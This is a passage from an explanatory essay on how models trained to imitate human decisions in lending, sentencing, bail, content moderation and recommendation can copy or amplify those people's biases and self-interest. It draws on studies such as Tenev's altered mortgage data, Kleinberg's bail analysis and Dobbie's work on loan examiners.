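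With the cut-off set to produce the same total number of denials as the altered record, the model denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants and 6.4% of the others. Deleting ethnicity had therefore left most of the artificial prejudice in place, because the ordinary contents of a mortgage application were good enough proxies for it, as clubs and colleges were in the invented hiring example.

However, the model did not deny the same people, because Tenev had chosen the extra denials at random and nothing in the files could identify them. The model's ranking of Hispanic applicants scored 0.765 against the lenders' original decisions but only 0.626 against the altered ones it had learned from, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). It still ranked applicants within the group fairly sensibly, but treated the whole group as riskier. The added prejudice would then mainly hurt Hispanic applicants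 with weaker finances, who were already near the cut-off.

Tenev also tried to remove the prejudice. One correction trains the model with ethnicity included, then averages the predictions it would make for each applicant if they belonged to each ethnic group. This cut the Hispanic denial rate to 13.5%. Another uses the more favourable prediction instead of the average, and cut the rate to 13.6%. But the second correction did much worse when Tenev based the prejudice on location, by denying applicants in the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic populations. It removed only a third of the added denials of Hispanic applicants, because the model had learned to mark down everyone in those areas. Averaging over counties as well as ethnicity worked better, but a developer would have to suspect that location was the problem before trying it.

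Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report that models trained on real mortgage decisions reproduced and amplified the racial bias in past approvals. Their result is harder to interpret than Tenev's because they didn't know exactly how much prejudice the data contained, as Tenev did, and had to estimate it with statistical methods for separating causes from correlations. The result is closer to what a lender would face, but it depends on those methods having worked.

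A model can also show disparities in lending without copying a bank's own files. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers prompted four language models to act as mortgage underwriters. They gave each model two versions of a real application, one placed in a mostly white neighbourhood and one in a minority neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was white. Mistral-7B treated the two versions almost identically. None of the models had been fitted to a particular lender's decisions for this task, though they may have absorbed associations from their general training text.

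### Sentencing tools in Malaysia

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, openly set out to learn from past sentences, working with Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned firm, on a tool that recommends a punishment after conviction. A magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020. At launch it covered drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The training labels were the sentences judges had imposed in earlier cases, which dated from 2014 to 2019 according to SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site. David Wong, the chief judge of the two states, said the tool would make sentences more consistent. He complained that under the existing system one offender might get a year in prison where another got only a fine.

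The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) lists the information judges enter into the AI tool: the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of drugs in a drug case. The developers removed race from the variables, but occupation and nationality could still act as proxies for it. A judge might have proper reasons to consider some of these facts. For instance, a job that supports a family may be a ground for leniency.

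*As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, April 2022) reported lawyers' objections to the tool. Hamid Ismail, who had defended a man sentenced with its help, complained that nobody had properly consulted the profession and that the Criminal Procedure Code did not provide for AI. "I think it's unconstitutional," he said. Lawyers also argued that software could not exercise a judge's discretion and that five years of cases was a narrow basis for sentencing.

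Chandran reported that judges had followed the tool's recommendation in about a third of cases. The tool recommended ten months in prison for an offender with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed twelve to deter other would-be offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In an assault case, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. The tool also recommended ten months for a third offender, who had 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, seven times as much as the first. The offenders' records or other circumstances may explain why the two recommendations were the same. In 2025 the High Court upheld the third offender's ten-month sentence, rejecting the argument that it was excessive.

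In July 2021 the federal judiciary announced that it would extend AI-assisted sentencing to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. The recommendations there draw on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur may receive advice based on how courts across the sea have sentenced. Research elsewhere suggests why this could matter. *Equality before the Law* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained separate models on judgments from different groups of cases and measured how often the models disagreed about the same case. They found much more inconsistency between regions than between genders. Using one region's sentences to advise courts in another may therefore make sentencing more uniform without making it more just.

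As of July 2026 the tool remained a non-binding guide, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, and Malaysia had no rules specifically for AI in criminal proceedings. The government expected to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of the year. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the tool's recommendations by race or nationality, so it is unknown whether the tool, which is meant to copy past sentences, also copies any prejudice in them.

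### Other models of court decisions

Researchers can test for disparities more easily in models they build themselves. For *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. At each stage of a case, the model predicts which of 20 events will come next, such as a bond decision, a guilty plea or a sentence that includes jail. Its inputs are the clerk's notes and the defendant's race, gender, age, charges and previous cases. It scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for guessing based on how common each event was.

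Rosen and Culotta then changed one fact at a time and recorded how the predictions changed. The number of previous cases had the largest effect. Race had a smaller effect, but the model still predicted more often that a court would find probable cause, the legal basis for continuing with a charge, when the defendant was Black. The test holds everything else constant when it changes a defendant's race, so if police had arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, that effect would appear under previous cases instead. The zero weight on ethnicity in the GRADE admissions model had a similar weakness.

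A model may also learn the habits of individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study of asylum rulings in which the chance of success varied greatly with the judge, the date and the location of the court. A model trained on these rulings scored 89.8% on a measure of accuracy, and 93.8% when the researchers kept only the judges who granted asylum very often or very rarely. They concluded that the model had learned who was deciding and little about the law. Some increase was inevitable, because a judge who refuses nearly everyone is easy to predict. Even so, a score of 90% is poor evidence of legal reasoning here. The variation between judges does not prove unfairness either, since some may have heard stronger cases than others.

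The same kind of model can serve as a check on judges. Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* describes a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of receiving an unusually long sentence. It bases the estimate on facts that should have no influence, such as the time of day and the race and gender of the judge and the defendant. The method can separate proper from improper influences because its developers decided beforehand which facts were legally irrelevant, rather than learning this from the sentences.

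### Moderators' removals on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion forums, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators remove comments that they think break the rules. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments removed from 100 of the largest subreddits. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they logged comments as people posted them, checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, and retrieved the text of those comments from their logs. They then trained a classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up (*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, 2019).

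Each comment in this dataset is labeled only "removed" or "not removed". The label is the same whether a moderator removed a comment for abuse, for being off topic or for supporting a politician the moderator opposed. A comment labeled "not removed" may have stayed up because no moderator noticed it.

In *Crossmod* (2019), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and other researchers present a moderation tool built from Reddit moderators' decisions. They first interviewed 11 moderators about what existing tools lacked. Crossmod combines classifiers trained on removal decisions from many subreddits to estimate how widely moderators would object to a new comment. The researchers tested it on simulated live conversations from two subreddits with more than ten million subscribers. It agreed with the moderators 86% of the time and caught over 87.5% of the comments they would have removed. The moderators said they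 would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged.

These figures are good evidence that a model can copy moderators, but they only measure agreement, and a model that had learned the moderators' political dislikes would also agree with them. Later, *SLM-Mod* (2024) reported that small language models trained on one community often moderate others well, and proposed using them on new forums that have no moderation history. A new forum that used such a model would inherit the blind spots of the moderators it was trained on, along with their experience.

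*Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) found that Reddit moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. The study estimated the political leanings of moderators and of the comments they removed, in a dataset that covered 1.2 million users. Users then posted less about politics in the forums where moderators had removed their comments. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang told the University of Michigan that the bias was not confined to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

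Moderators may remove more comments from people who disagree with most of a forum because those people are ruder to its members, even if the moderators apply the rules fairly. Experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. Nautilus' *The anonymous culture cops of the internet* describes a study in which participants chose which comments to delete. Those who identified very strongly with a political cause deleted about 13–18% more of the comments that opposed it than of those that supported it, even when the comments were inoffensive. For participants with weaker attachments, the difference was 0–9%.

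Analysts can use a model of removals to look for unwritten rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) does this for 97 of the subreddits in the earlier dataset by searching for the terms that best predict removal in each. If a politician's name strongly predicted removal, analysts would need to investigate whether the moderators disliked the politician's supporters or whether those supporters often broke the rules.

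### Whose idea of offence a model learns

Related studies train models on people's ratings of how offensive comments are. These ratings play the same role in training as moderators' decisions, though the raters don't remove comments themselves. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten paid workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on an equal mixture, and tested each on new comments with ratings from each group.

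Women found the comments slightly less toxic than men did on average, and they agreed with one another less. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. Classifiers trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%, respectively. Both were worse at matching women's judgements, and training on women's labels instead of men's hardly helped. Women's lower agreement may be the reason, because a model cannot predict labels well if the people who supply them often disagree.

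The figures reported by Binns and colleagues suggest that the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic, and were about equally good at leaving acceptable comments alone. The researchers instead interpret the result as a tendency to flag comments that women found acceptable. They did not conclude that the systems were sexist, and had chosen gender mainly because the data made it easy to study. The classifiers' strongest signals of toxicity were much the same for both sexes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model takes on the standards of the group that trained it.

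Political differences between raters may matter more. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) reports that raters' politics were associated with how they labelled comments supporting LGBTQ+ people, and warns that models could reproduce the difference. The standards of a small group of raters can also affect moderation far beyond the project they worked on. Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments, grew partly out of the Wikipedia project that Binns and colleagues studied, and by 2017 the New York Times was using it to moderate readers' comments.

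### How strong the evidence is

The studies measured different things, and few measured both the bias in the human decisions and the bias in the model trained on them.

| Case | What the model learned to predict | Group difference measured | Evidence of copied bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest's model for new student loans | Earlier refinancing decisions, allegedly | None for the copied decisions | Alleged, and Earnest denies it |
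| Tenev | Mortgage decisions with added prejudice | Hispanic denial rate of 17.3%, against 9.5% before the prejudice | Demonstrated, but for artificial prejudice |
| Malaysian sentencing tool | Sentences in earlier cases | No known figure | None |
| Rosen and Culotta | The next event in a criminal case | Race mattered less than previous cases | Inconclusive |
| *Crossmod* | Moderators' removals | None by politics | Untested |
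| Binns and colleagues | Men's and women's ratings of toxicity | 4 points fewer of women's toxic comments caught | Weak |

Lending has the strongest evidence, because Tenev knew how much prejudice was in the data and could see how much of it the model reproduced. Real prejudice may be less random than the prejudice in Tenev's data, and so easier for a model to learn. In moderation, Huang and colleagues measured bias in removals, and Crossmod's developers showed that a model can predict removals well, but the two studies used different data. Training a classifier on the removals that Huang and colleagues studied, then testing it on equally rude comments from the left and the right, could provide better evidence than Tenev's, because the bias would be real.

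The evidence on sentencing is the weakest. For more than six years, Malaysia's courts have used a tool based on past sentences. A basic check would be to run the same case through it with a different nationality or occupation, as Joe Collier did with sex and race at St George's.

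## What averaging over many decisions removes and what it keeps

An imitation model's prediction for an applicant is roughly an average of what people decided about similar applicants. That average can be better than the decisions behind it. A loan officer who refuses a good application at the end of a bad day would probably have approved it the next morning, and a model fitted to thousands of decisions gives that one refusal almost no weight. But if the officer refuses women every day, averaging preserves that bias.

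Suppose the recruiter in the earlier example is in a different mood for each file, and her mood typically adds or subtracts one point from her impression of the applicant. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so over 100 similar files her moods shift her average impression by only about a tenth of a point. Her prejudice against women lowers her impression of every female applicant by one point, so it lowers the average for women by one point no matter how many files she reads.

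Averaging weakens a prejudice that only some decision-makers hold, but applies it to more people. Suppose ten recruiters share a firm's applications at random. Nine shortlist half of the men and half of the women with a given score, while the tenth shortlists half of the men but only a quarter of the women. A model trained on all their decisions would predict a 50% chance of being shortlisted for men with that score and 47.5% for women. The gap is a tenth as large as the biased recruiter's, but it now affects every woman who applies instead of one in ten.

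Averaging also removes good reasons that nobody recorded. A loan officer might approve a weak application because the applicant missed payments while caring for a sick child. If the data has no column for this, the model becomes very slightly more lenient towards everyone who missed payments. A model's ability to make better decisions than the people it copies therefore depends on whether the unrecorded part of their decisions is mostly useful information or mostly noise.

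### Models of clinicians and admissions committees

Psychologists tested this long before modern machine learning. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. They judged 861 patients using only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg built a linear model (a weighted sum of the scores, as in GRADE). He chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

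The models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they copied. On average, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a larger difference in a 1971 study of graduate admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology department. He fitted a linear model to the admissions committee's ratings of applicants, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college, and called the method "judgmental bootstrapping". Staff later rated the progress of 111 students whom the committee had admitted. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the students' later progress, and the model's at 0.25.

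Dawes's 1979 review, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, compared the models of the experts with linear models whose weights were random, except that each fact counted in the sensible direction, so that better grades always helped. The random models averaged 0.30 for the patients, about the same as the models of the clinicians, and 0.39 for the students, much better than the model of the committee. These results weaken the case that the models of the experts had extracted the experts' wisdom and left out their inconsistency.

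Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a few sensible facts in the same way every time. The experts' sense of how much each fact mattered added little to the predictions about patients. In the admissions study it may have done harm, because the model had copied the committee's poor choice of weights. But that study had only 111 students, all of whom the committee had already selected, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

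### Bail decisions in New York

New York City's bail courts provide a much larger test. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk of the defendant failing to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The paper calls failure to appear "crime" for convenience, so its headline result about crime is about missed court dates.

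Kleinberg and colleagues first trained an outcome model to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if courts used the model's ranking to release the lowest-risk defendants first. At the judges' release rate, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, courts could jail 42.0% fewer people with the same level of failures to appear. The journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), gives 24.7% and 41.9%.

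These are estimates of what could happen if judges followed the model in every case. The simulation also assumed that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but judges may have jailed them for good reasons that the records do not contain. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court if released. The reduction in missed court dates was still 58% as large as in the main simulation.

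### A model of the bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an imitation model on the same facts, with the judge's decision to release or jail as the label. This model had no data on what defendants did afterwards. It also lacked information the judges got from seeing each defendant in person, such as clothing and demeanour. If judges used this extra information well, the model should have done worse than they did.

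Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare the two by sorting the judges into five groups by leniency. Judges in the second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than those in the most lenient group, and this reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The researchers then used the imitation model to select more people to jail from among the defendants the most lenient judges had released, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to jail.

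The imitation model reduced missed court dates by the same 9.9% while jailing only 4.7 percentage points more defendants instead of 6.6, which is 28.8% less added detention. If it had jailed the full 6.6 points more, it would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%. Copying the judges' decisions achieved roughly half the improvement of predicting defendants' behaviour directly. These comparisons come from the 2017 working paper.

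Pooling the opinions of many judges cannot fully explain why the model did well, even though the average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses. When Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, these models also outperformed the actual judges. An imitation model also did better than the judges in a second dataset, of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties.

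Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges did more harm than good by responding to things beyond the recorded facts, such as their own mood or the defendant's appearance. That conclusion is reasonable if the only aim is to get people to court. In this analysis, a judge's decision to release a defendant so that he could look after his children would count as noise. A later section discusses whether a single outcome is a fair test of such decisions.

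The comparison tested the imitation model's accuracy, not whether it kept any racial bias the judges had. The paper's results on race concern the outcome model, and the imitation model might have behaved quite differently. At the judges' release rate, 90.1% of the people the outcome model would have jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. When the researchers capped the numbers of Black and Hispanic defendants it could jail at the judges' totals, it still reduced missed court dates by almost as much.

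The judges' decisions probably contained some bias for the imitation model to copy. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* attributes about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination rather than differences in risk. The model did not use race, but the charge and criminal record may have been proxies for it. The model could therefore have removed the effect of the judges' moods, kept their harsher treatment of Black defendants, and still been more accurate than the judges.

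Consistent decisions can also be bad ones. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which uses half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges, suggests that a judge may care little about the facts of a case if researchers can predict the decision before the hearing. If a judge automatically refuses applicants from one country, those decisions contain little noise for a model to remove, so it will learn the habit.

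### How a cut-off can enlarge a bias

Averaging leaves a shared prejudice the same size, but the prejudice can have a larger effect once an employer turns the model's probabilities into decisions. In the running example, the recruiter shortlists 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women with a test score of 5.5, and an accurate imitation model predicts the same figures. If the employer then shortlists everyone with a prediction above 50%, that includes all of the men with that score and none of the women, so the gap grows from 25 percentage points to 100.

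| Test score | Men the recruiter shortlists | Women the recruiter shortlists | Men above the model's 50% cut-off | Women above the model's 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% | None | None |
| 5.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | All | None |
| 6.5 | 87.5% | 62.5% | All | All |

Because the recruiter's impressions varied, women with a score of 5.5 had some chance of being selected. The model cannot take those impressions into account, so it gives all of these women the same prediction, and the cut-off rejects them all. Removing noise made the model of the bail judges more accurate, but here it makes the prejudice decisive.

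This does not necessarily widen the gap among applicants as a whole. The model's cut-off is 5 for men and 6 for women, the same one-point penalty the recruiter applied. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the recruiter and the model would both shortlist 50% of men and 40% of women. But the recruiter's prejudice lowers the chances of women with scores anywhere from 3 to 8, while the model's higher cut-off for women affects only those scoring between 5 and 6, who are all rejected. The model's overall gap is therefore larger than the recruiter's if many applicants score in that range, and smaller if most score well above or below it.

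An employer could instead select applicants at random in proportion to the model's predictions, taking 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women who scored 5.5. This would bring the gap back down to the recruiter's 25 points, but it would also restore the randomness that averaging had removed, and few employers would want to tell applicants that the decision was random.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, make a similar argument about recommender systems, which rank things such as posts or films by how likely a user is to choose them. They describe a user's tendency to click on an item as

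c = α + δg + x + z

Here α is a baseline, g indicates whether the item comes from someone in the user's own group, δ is the size of the group's effect, x is the effect of the item's recorded features, and z is everything else. A model that averages over items with the same recorded features removes z but keeps δ. The group effect stays the same size, but less other variation remains to outweigh it.

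In a simulation, Agan and colleagues set the group effect, δ, to 0.01 and let x and z vary by 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. If those two figures are standard deviations, a random item from the favoured group has a higher click tendency than a random item from the other group about 56% of the time, but a higher prediction about 76% of the time. A user who is close to indifferent could therefore get a list that clearly favours one group.

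### Hasty and deliberate choices

People in a hurry may favour others like themselves without intending to, and may stop doing so when they have time to think. Agan and colleagues call this behaviour automatic. If haste pushes people's choices in the same direction each time, averaging will keep the resulting bias, and a model may treat it as something they want.

To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a set of recommendations. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly gave each one a recommender's name that suggested a race and gender. To create time pressure in half of the conditions, they gave participants five minutes, warned them that this was not long, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They gave the other participants 15 minutes and told them that this was plenty.

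Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group rather than another, though this difference was only weakly significant. For rushed participants the difference was 3.1 points. A second experiment with 753 white men did not replicate the result. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was statistically significant.

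In each experiment, Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the rushed participants' choices and another on the unrushed participants' choices. They used 70% of the participants for training and tested both recommenders on the same remaining participants. The figures below show how many places higher the recommenders ranked films from a participant's own group.

| Experiment | Own-group preference in choices, unrushed | Own-group preference in choices, rushed | Ranking advantage, trained on unrushed choices | Ranking advantage, trained on rushed choices |
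|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 981 people | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second, 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory well. In the second, both recommenders showed a clear preference for the participants' own group, although the researchers could not detect one in the participants' choices. Agan and colleagues see this as an example of how averaging can make a small bias easier to detect and increase its effects.

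The second experiment's result could also be due to chance. A recommender can learn a chance pattern from its training data and then apply it consistently to everyone. Testing it on new people would not expose this error, because the test measured how the recommender ranked films for them, not whether they shared the preference. Oddly, rushed participants also showed the smaller preference in their choices but produced the more biased recommender.

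Larger experiments may help settle this. Agan (2025) registered two, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed participants would have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other. No results appear to have been published. Each experiment was estimated in the registration to reliably detect an effect of rushing of at least 2.1 percentage points. The effect in the earlier experiment was 1.7 points (3.1 minus 1.4), so the new experiments could miss an effect of that size.

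### Two Facebook algorithms

The same 2023 paper contains the audit of Facebook's News Feed and friend suggestions that *The Inversion Problem* cites. Agan and colleagues expected less bias in the friend suggestions because people scroll through posts quickly but think more carefully before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, respondents did describe their choices of friends as more deliberate.

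In the US audit, 662 people shared their screens over Zoom while research staff recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feeds. The users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post, and the staff noted the friend's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race an average of 1.19 places higher. This was enough to put own-race posts from the bottom quarter of users' ratings above other-race posts from the next quarter.

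The staff also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of these users. They detected no preference for people of the user's own race, and the data were precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

A second audit, of 200 users in India, compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts from friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The estimated difference in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with so few users the true difference could have been as large as 0.84 places. The Indian results therefore give much weaker support to the claim that friend suggestions were unbiased.

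The theory predicts this contrast between the two algorithms, but haste is only one possible explanation. Outsiders do not know exactly how either algorithm works or what data Facebook used to train it. Friend suggestions may depend more on shared friends than on users' past choices, for example. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic behaviour.

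They also measured users' preferences differently for the two algorithms, asking how much the user wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was. A user may know someone well and not want to add them as a friend, so finding no racial gap among equally familiar people does not rule out a gap among people the user would be equally happy to add.

Users might also have hidden a preference for their own race when they rated posts. Agan and colleagues did not tell users the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, though people can give answers they think are respectable without knowing what a study is about.

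For 104 of the US users, the staff also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 59.9% of those posts, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in News Feed and 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see. News Feed was thus closer than users' recent behaviour to what they said they wanted, although that behaviour partly depended on which posts News Feed had shown them. A system that learned only from their reactions would estimate a stronger preference for their own group than their ratings suggest.

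## How the decision-makers' own interests enter the record

Averaging many people's decisions does not remove a prejudice they share, and it may not remove a shared interest either. A loan officer, for example, may approve a doubtful loan to earn a bonus, and a manager may reject an unusual applicant because nobody will blame her for failing to hire someone who would have done well.

Suppose a loan officer approves an application whenever

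D + w·P ≥ 0

Here D is the bank's expected profit from the loan, and P is what the officer personally expects to gain or lose by approving it, both in pounds. The weight w is how much of the bank's profit he would give up to gain £1 himself. A perfectly dutiful officer has a w of 0, but this officer's is 10. He refuses an applicant who would earn the bank £100 but cost him £15 in bonus, because 100 − 150 is below zero. He approves another who would lose the bank £100 but earn him £15.

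The bank's files record only whether each application was approved or refused, so a model trained to imitate the loan officer learns the combined effect of the bank's interests and his own. Suppose he gives each pound of his expected bonus ten times the weight of a pound of the bank's expected profit. Suppose also that borrowers with irregular incomes are more likely to miss an early payment, which lowers the bank's expected profit by £20 and his expected bonus by £5. In his decisions, an irregular income then counts as a loss of £20 + (10 × £5), or £70. An accurate imitation model will therefore treat it as three and a half times as bad for the bank as it really is. If immigrants have irregular incomes more often, the model will refuse too many of them, even though the officer never considered where anyone was born.

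A payoff that is the same for every applicant does less damage. If the officer earned £5 for each approval, he would be too lenient by £50 with everyone but would still rank applicants in the right order, so the bank could correct the model with a stricter cut-off. A payoff that differs between applicants changes their order, and moving the cut-off cannot correct that.

### Loan examiners at a British lender

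*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company whose loan examiners had an interest of this kind. The company made small, unsecured loans, averaging about £290 at an annual interest rate of 663%. Customers in good standing could top up their loans after a month, and most of the company's profit came from top-ups and further loans over the next year or two.

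The examiners interviewed first-time applicants and could only accept or reject them, because the company set the loan amounts and interest rates. Each examiner earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The bonus did not depend on long-run profit. Staff turnover was 62% over six months, so few examiners would have stayed long enough for the company to judge them on it.

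Dobbie and colleagues set out how this contract could produce a bias without prejudice or mistaken beliefs. In their model, an examiner approves an applicant if

b·β·L ≥ t

Let L be the applicant's expected long-run profit, and β how strongly that profit shows up in the short-run result that determines the examiner's bonus. The bonus rate is b, and t is the examiner's perceived cost of approving a loan. The examiner therefore approves a loan only if L is at least t/(bβ). If b is 0.1 and t is £10, the minimum is £200 for a group with a β of 0.5 and £400 for a group with a β of 0.25. The examiner applies the same bonus standard to both groups, but the company loses every applicant in the second group who would have brought in between £200 and £400.

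Gary Becker's outcome test checks for such a gap by comparing the profit from each group's marginal applicants, the people who only just qualify for a loan. If marginal immigrants are more profitable than marginal native-born applicants, the examiners must have demanded more of immigrants. Comparing the average profit from each group's loans isn't enough, because a group with many excellent applicants will have a high average even if examiners hold everyone to the same standard.

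It was possible to study these people because the company used a blind rotation system, which sent each applicant to one of the examiners on duty, effectively at random. Foreign-born applicants, however, saw only examiners from their own background. Suppose a strict examiner lends to 60 of 100 applicants and a lenient one lends to 70 of a similar 100. If the lenient examiner's applicants bring in £3,000 more in total, the ten extra borrowers bring in an average of £300 each. Dobbie and colleagues applied a statistical version of this comparison to 45,507 applications and 254 examiners.

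| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default rate on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant and native-born | £570 higher for immigrants | 2.5 points lower for immigrants |
| Older and younger | £348 higher for older applicants | 14.4 points lower for older applicants |
| Women and men | £10 lower for women | 8.3 points lower for women |

Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197 each, so marginal immigrants were almost four times as profitable. Marginal older applicants were about twice as profitable as younger ones. Both profit gaps were statistically significant, but none of the differences in default were significant. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the examiners were unbiased when judged by default, the measure that affected their pay.

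The default figures alone only weakly support that conclusion because they are imprecise. The true default rate of marginal older applicants could plausibly have been anywhere from 35 percentage points lower than that of younger ones to 6 points higher. A much lower rate would suggest that examiners held older people to a higher standard even by the short-run measure, as one would expect from ordinary prejudice.

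A comparison with two algorithms is more persuasive. Dobbie and colleagues trained one to predict default on the first loan and the other to predict long-run profit. They compared the most lenient fifth of examiners with the next fifth, whose rejection rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. The stricter group's default rate was 2.3 points lower. With as many extra rejections, the default algorithm could have cut the rate by 4.8 points, while rejecting people at random would have barely changed it. The stricter group also earned the company £29 less per applicant, which was worse than rejecting people at random, while the profit algorithm would have earned £38 more. The examiners were fairly good at avoiding the defaults that reduced their bonuses but bad at finding profitable customers.

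Immigrants and older people were also more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit, as the theory requires. Dobbie and colleagues suspect that these applicants had less money set aside for unexpected bills, but lacked the data to check. Prejudice is a less plausible explanation, since immigrants usually saw an examiner from their own background and the examiners tended to be older.

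If the company had used the profit algorithm, it would have earned an estimated 61% more per applicant on marginal decisions and 21% more across all applicants. These estimates assume that the algorithm also predicts correctly for people who never received a loan. Among borrowers with the same predicted profit, actual profits did not differ by nationality, age or sex, so the researchers found no sign that the algorithm was biased. But using the algorithm might not have made applicants better off, because the effects of such expensive credit on borrowers are largely unknown.

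The profit algorithm learned from outcomes, and Dobbie and colleagues did not train a model to imitate the examiners. If the company had trained one on the examiners' approvals, as Earnest allegedly did with its past lending decisions, the model would probably have rejected the same profitable immigrants and older people. This inference is fairly safe because the examiners' decisions partly followed a pattern that an algorithm could find in the recorded facts.

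### Moral hazard in medical records

A doctor may order a test that a patient does not need because it brings in revenue or protects the doctor from risk. In *Are We Over-Testing?*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018) discuss this as moral hazard.

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) argues that algorithms trained on health data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement, because health records imperfectly measure both patients' characteristics and the condition an algorithm is supposed to predict.

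Even an outcome label such as a heart attack diagnosis depends partly on a doctor's decision to test, because a hospital can record a heart attack only if the patient comes in and a doctor looks for one. Suppose ten in every 1,000 patients have had a heart attack, whether or not they have generous insurance. Doctors readily test the well-insured patients and find nine of the ten cases, but they test the others less and find only five. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses will rate well-insured patients as almost twice as likely to have had a heart attack. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to test, it will find even more of the cases among well-insured patients and fewer among the others, and a model trained on the new records will exaggerate the difference further.

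In *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) measured how well doctors choose whom to test. They used data from 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015 and trained a model on the test results. By the usual standards of cost-effectiveness, they would cut 62% of the tests. Payment per test could help explain this excess.

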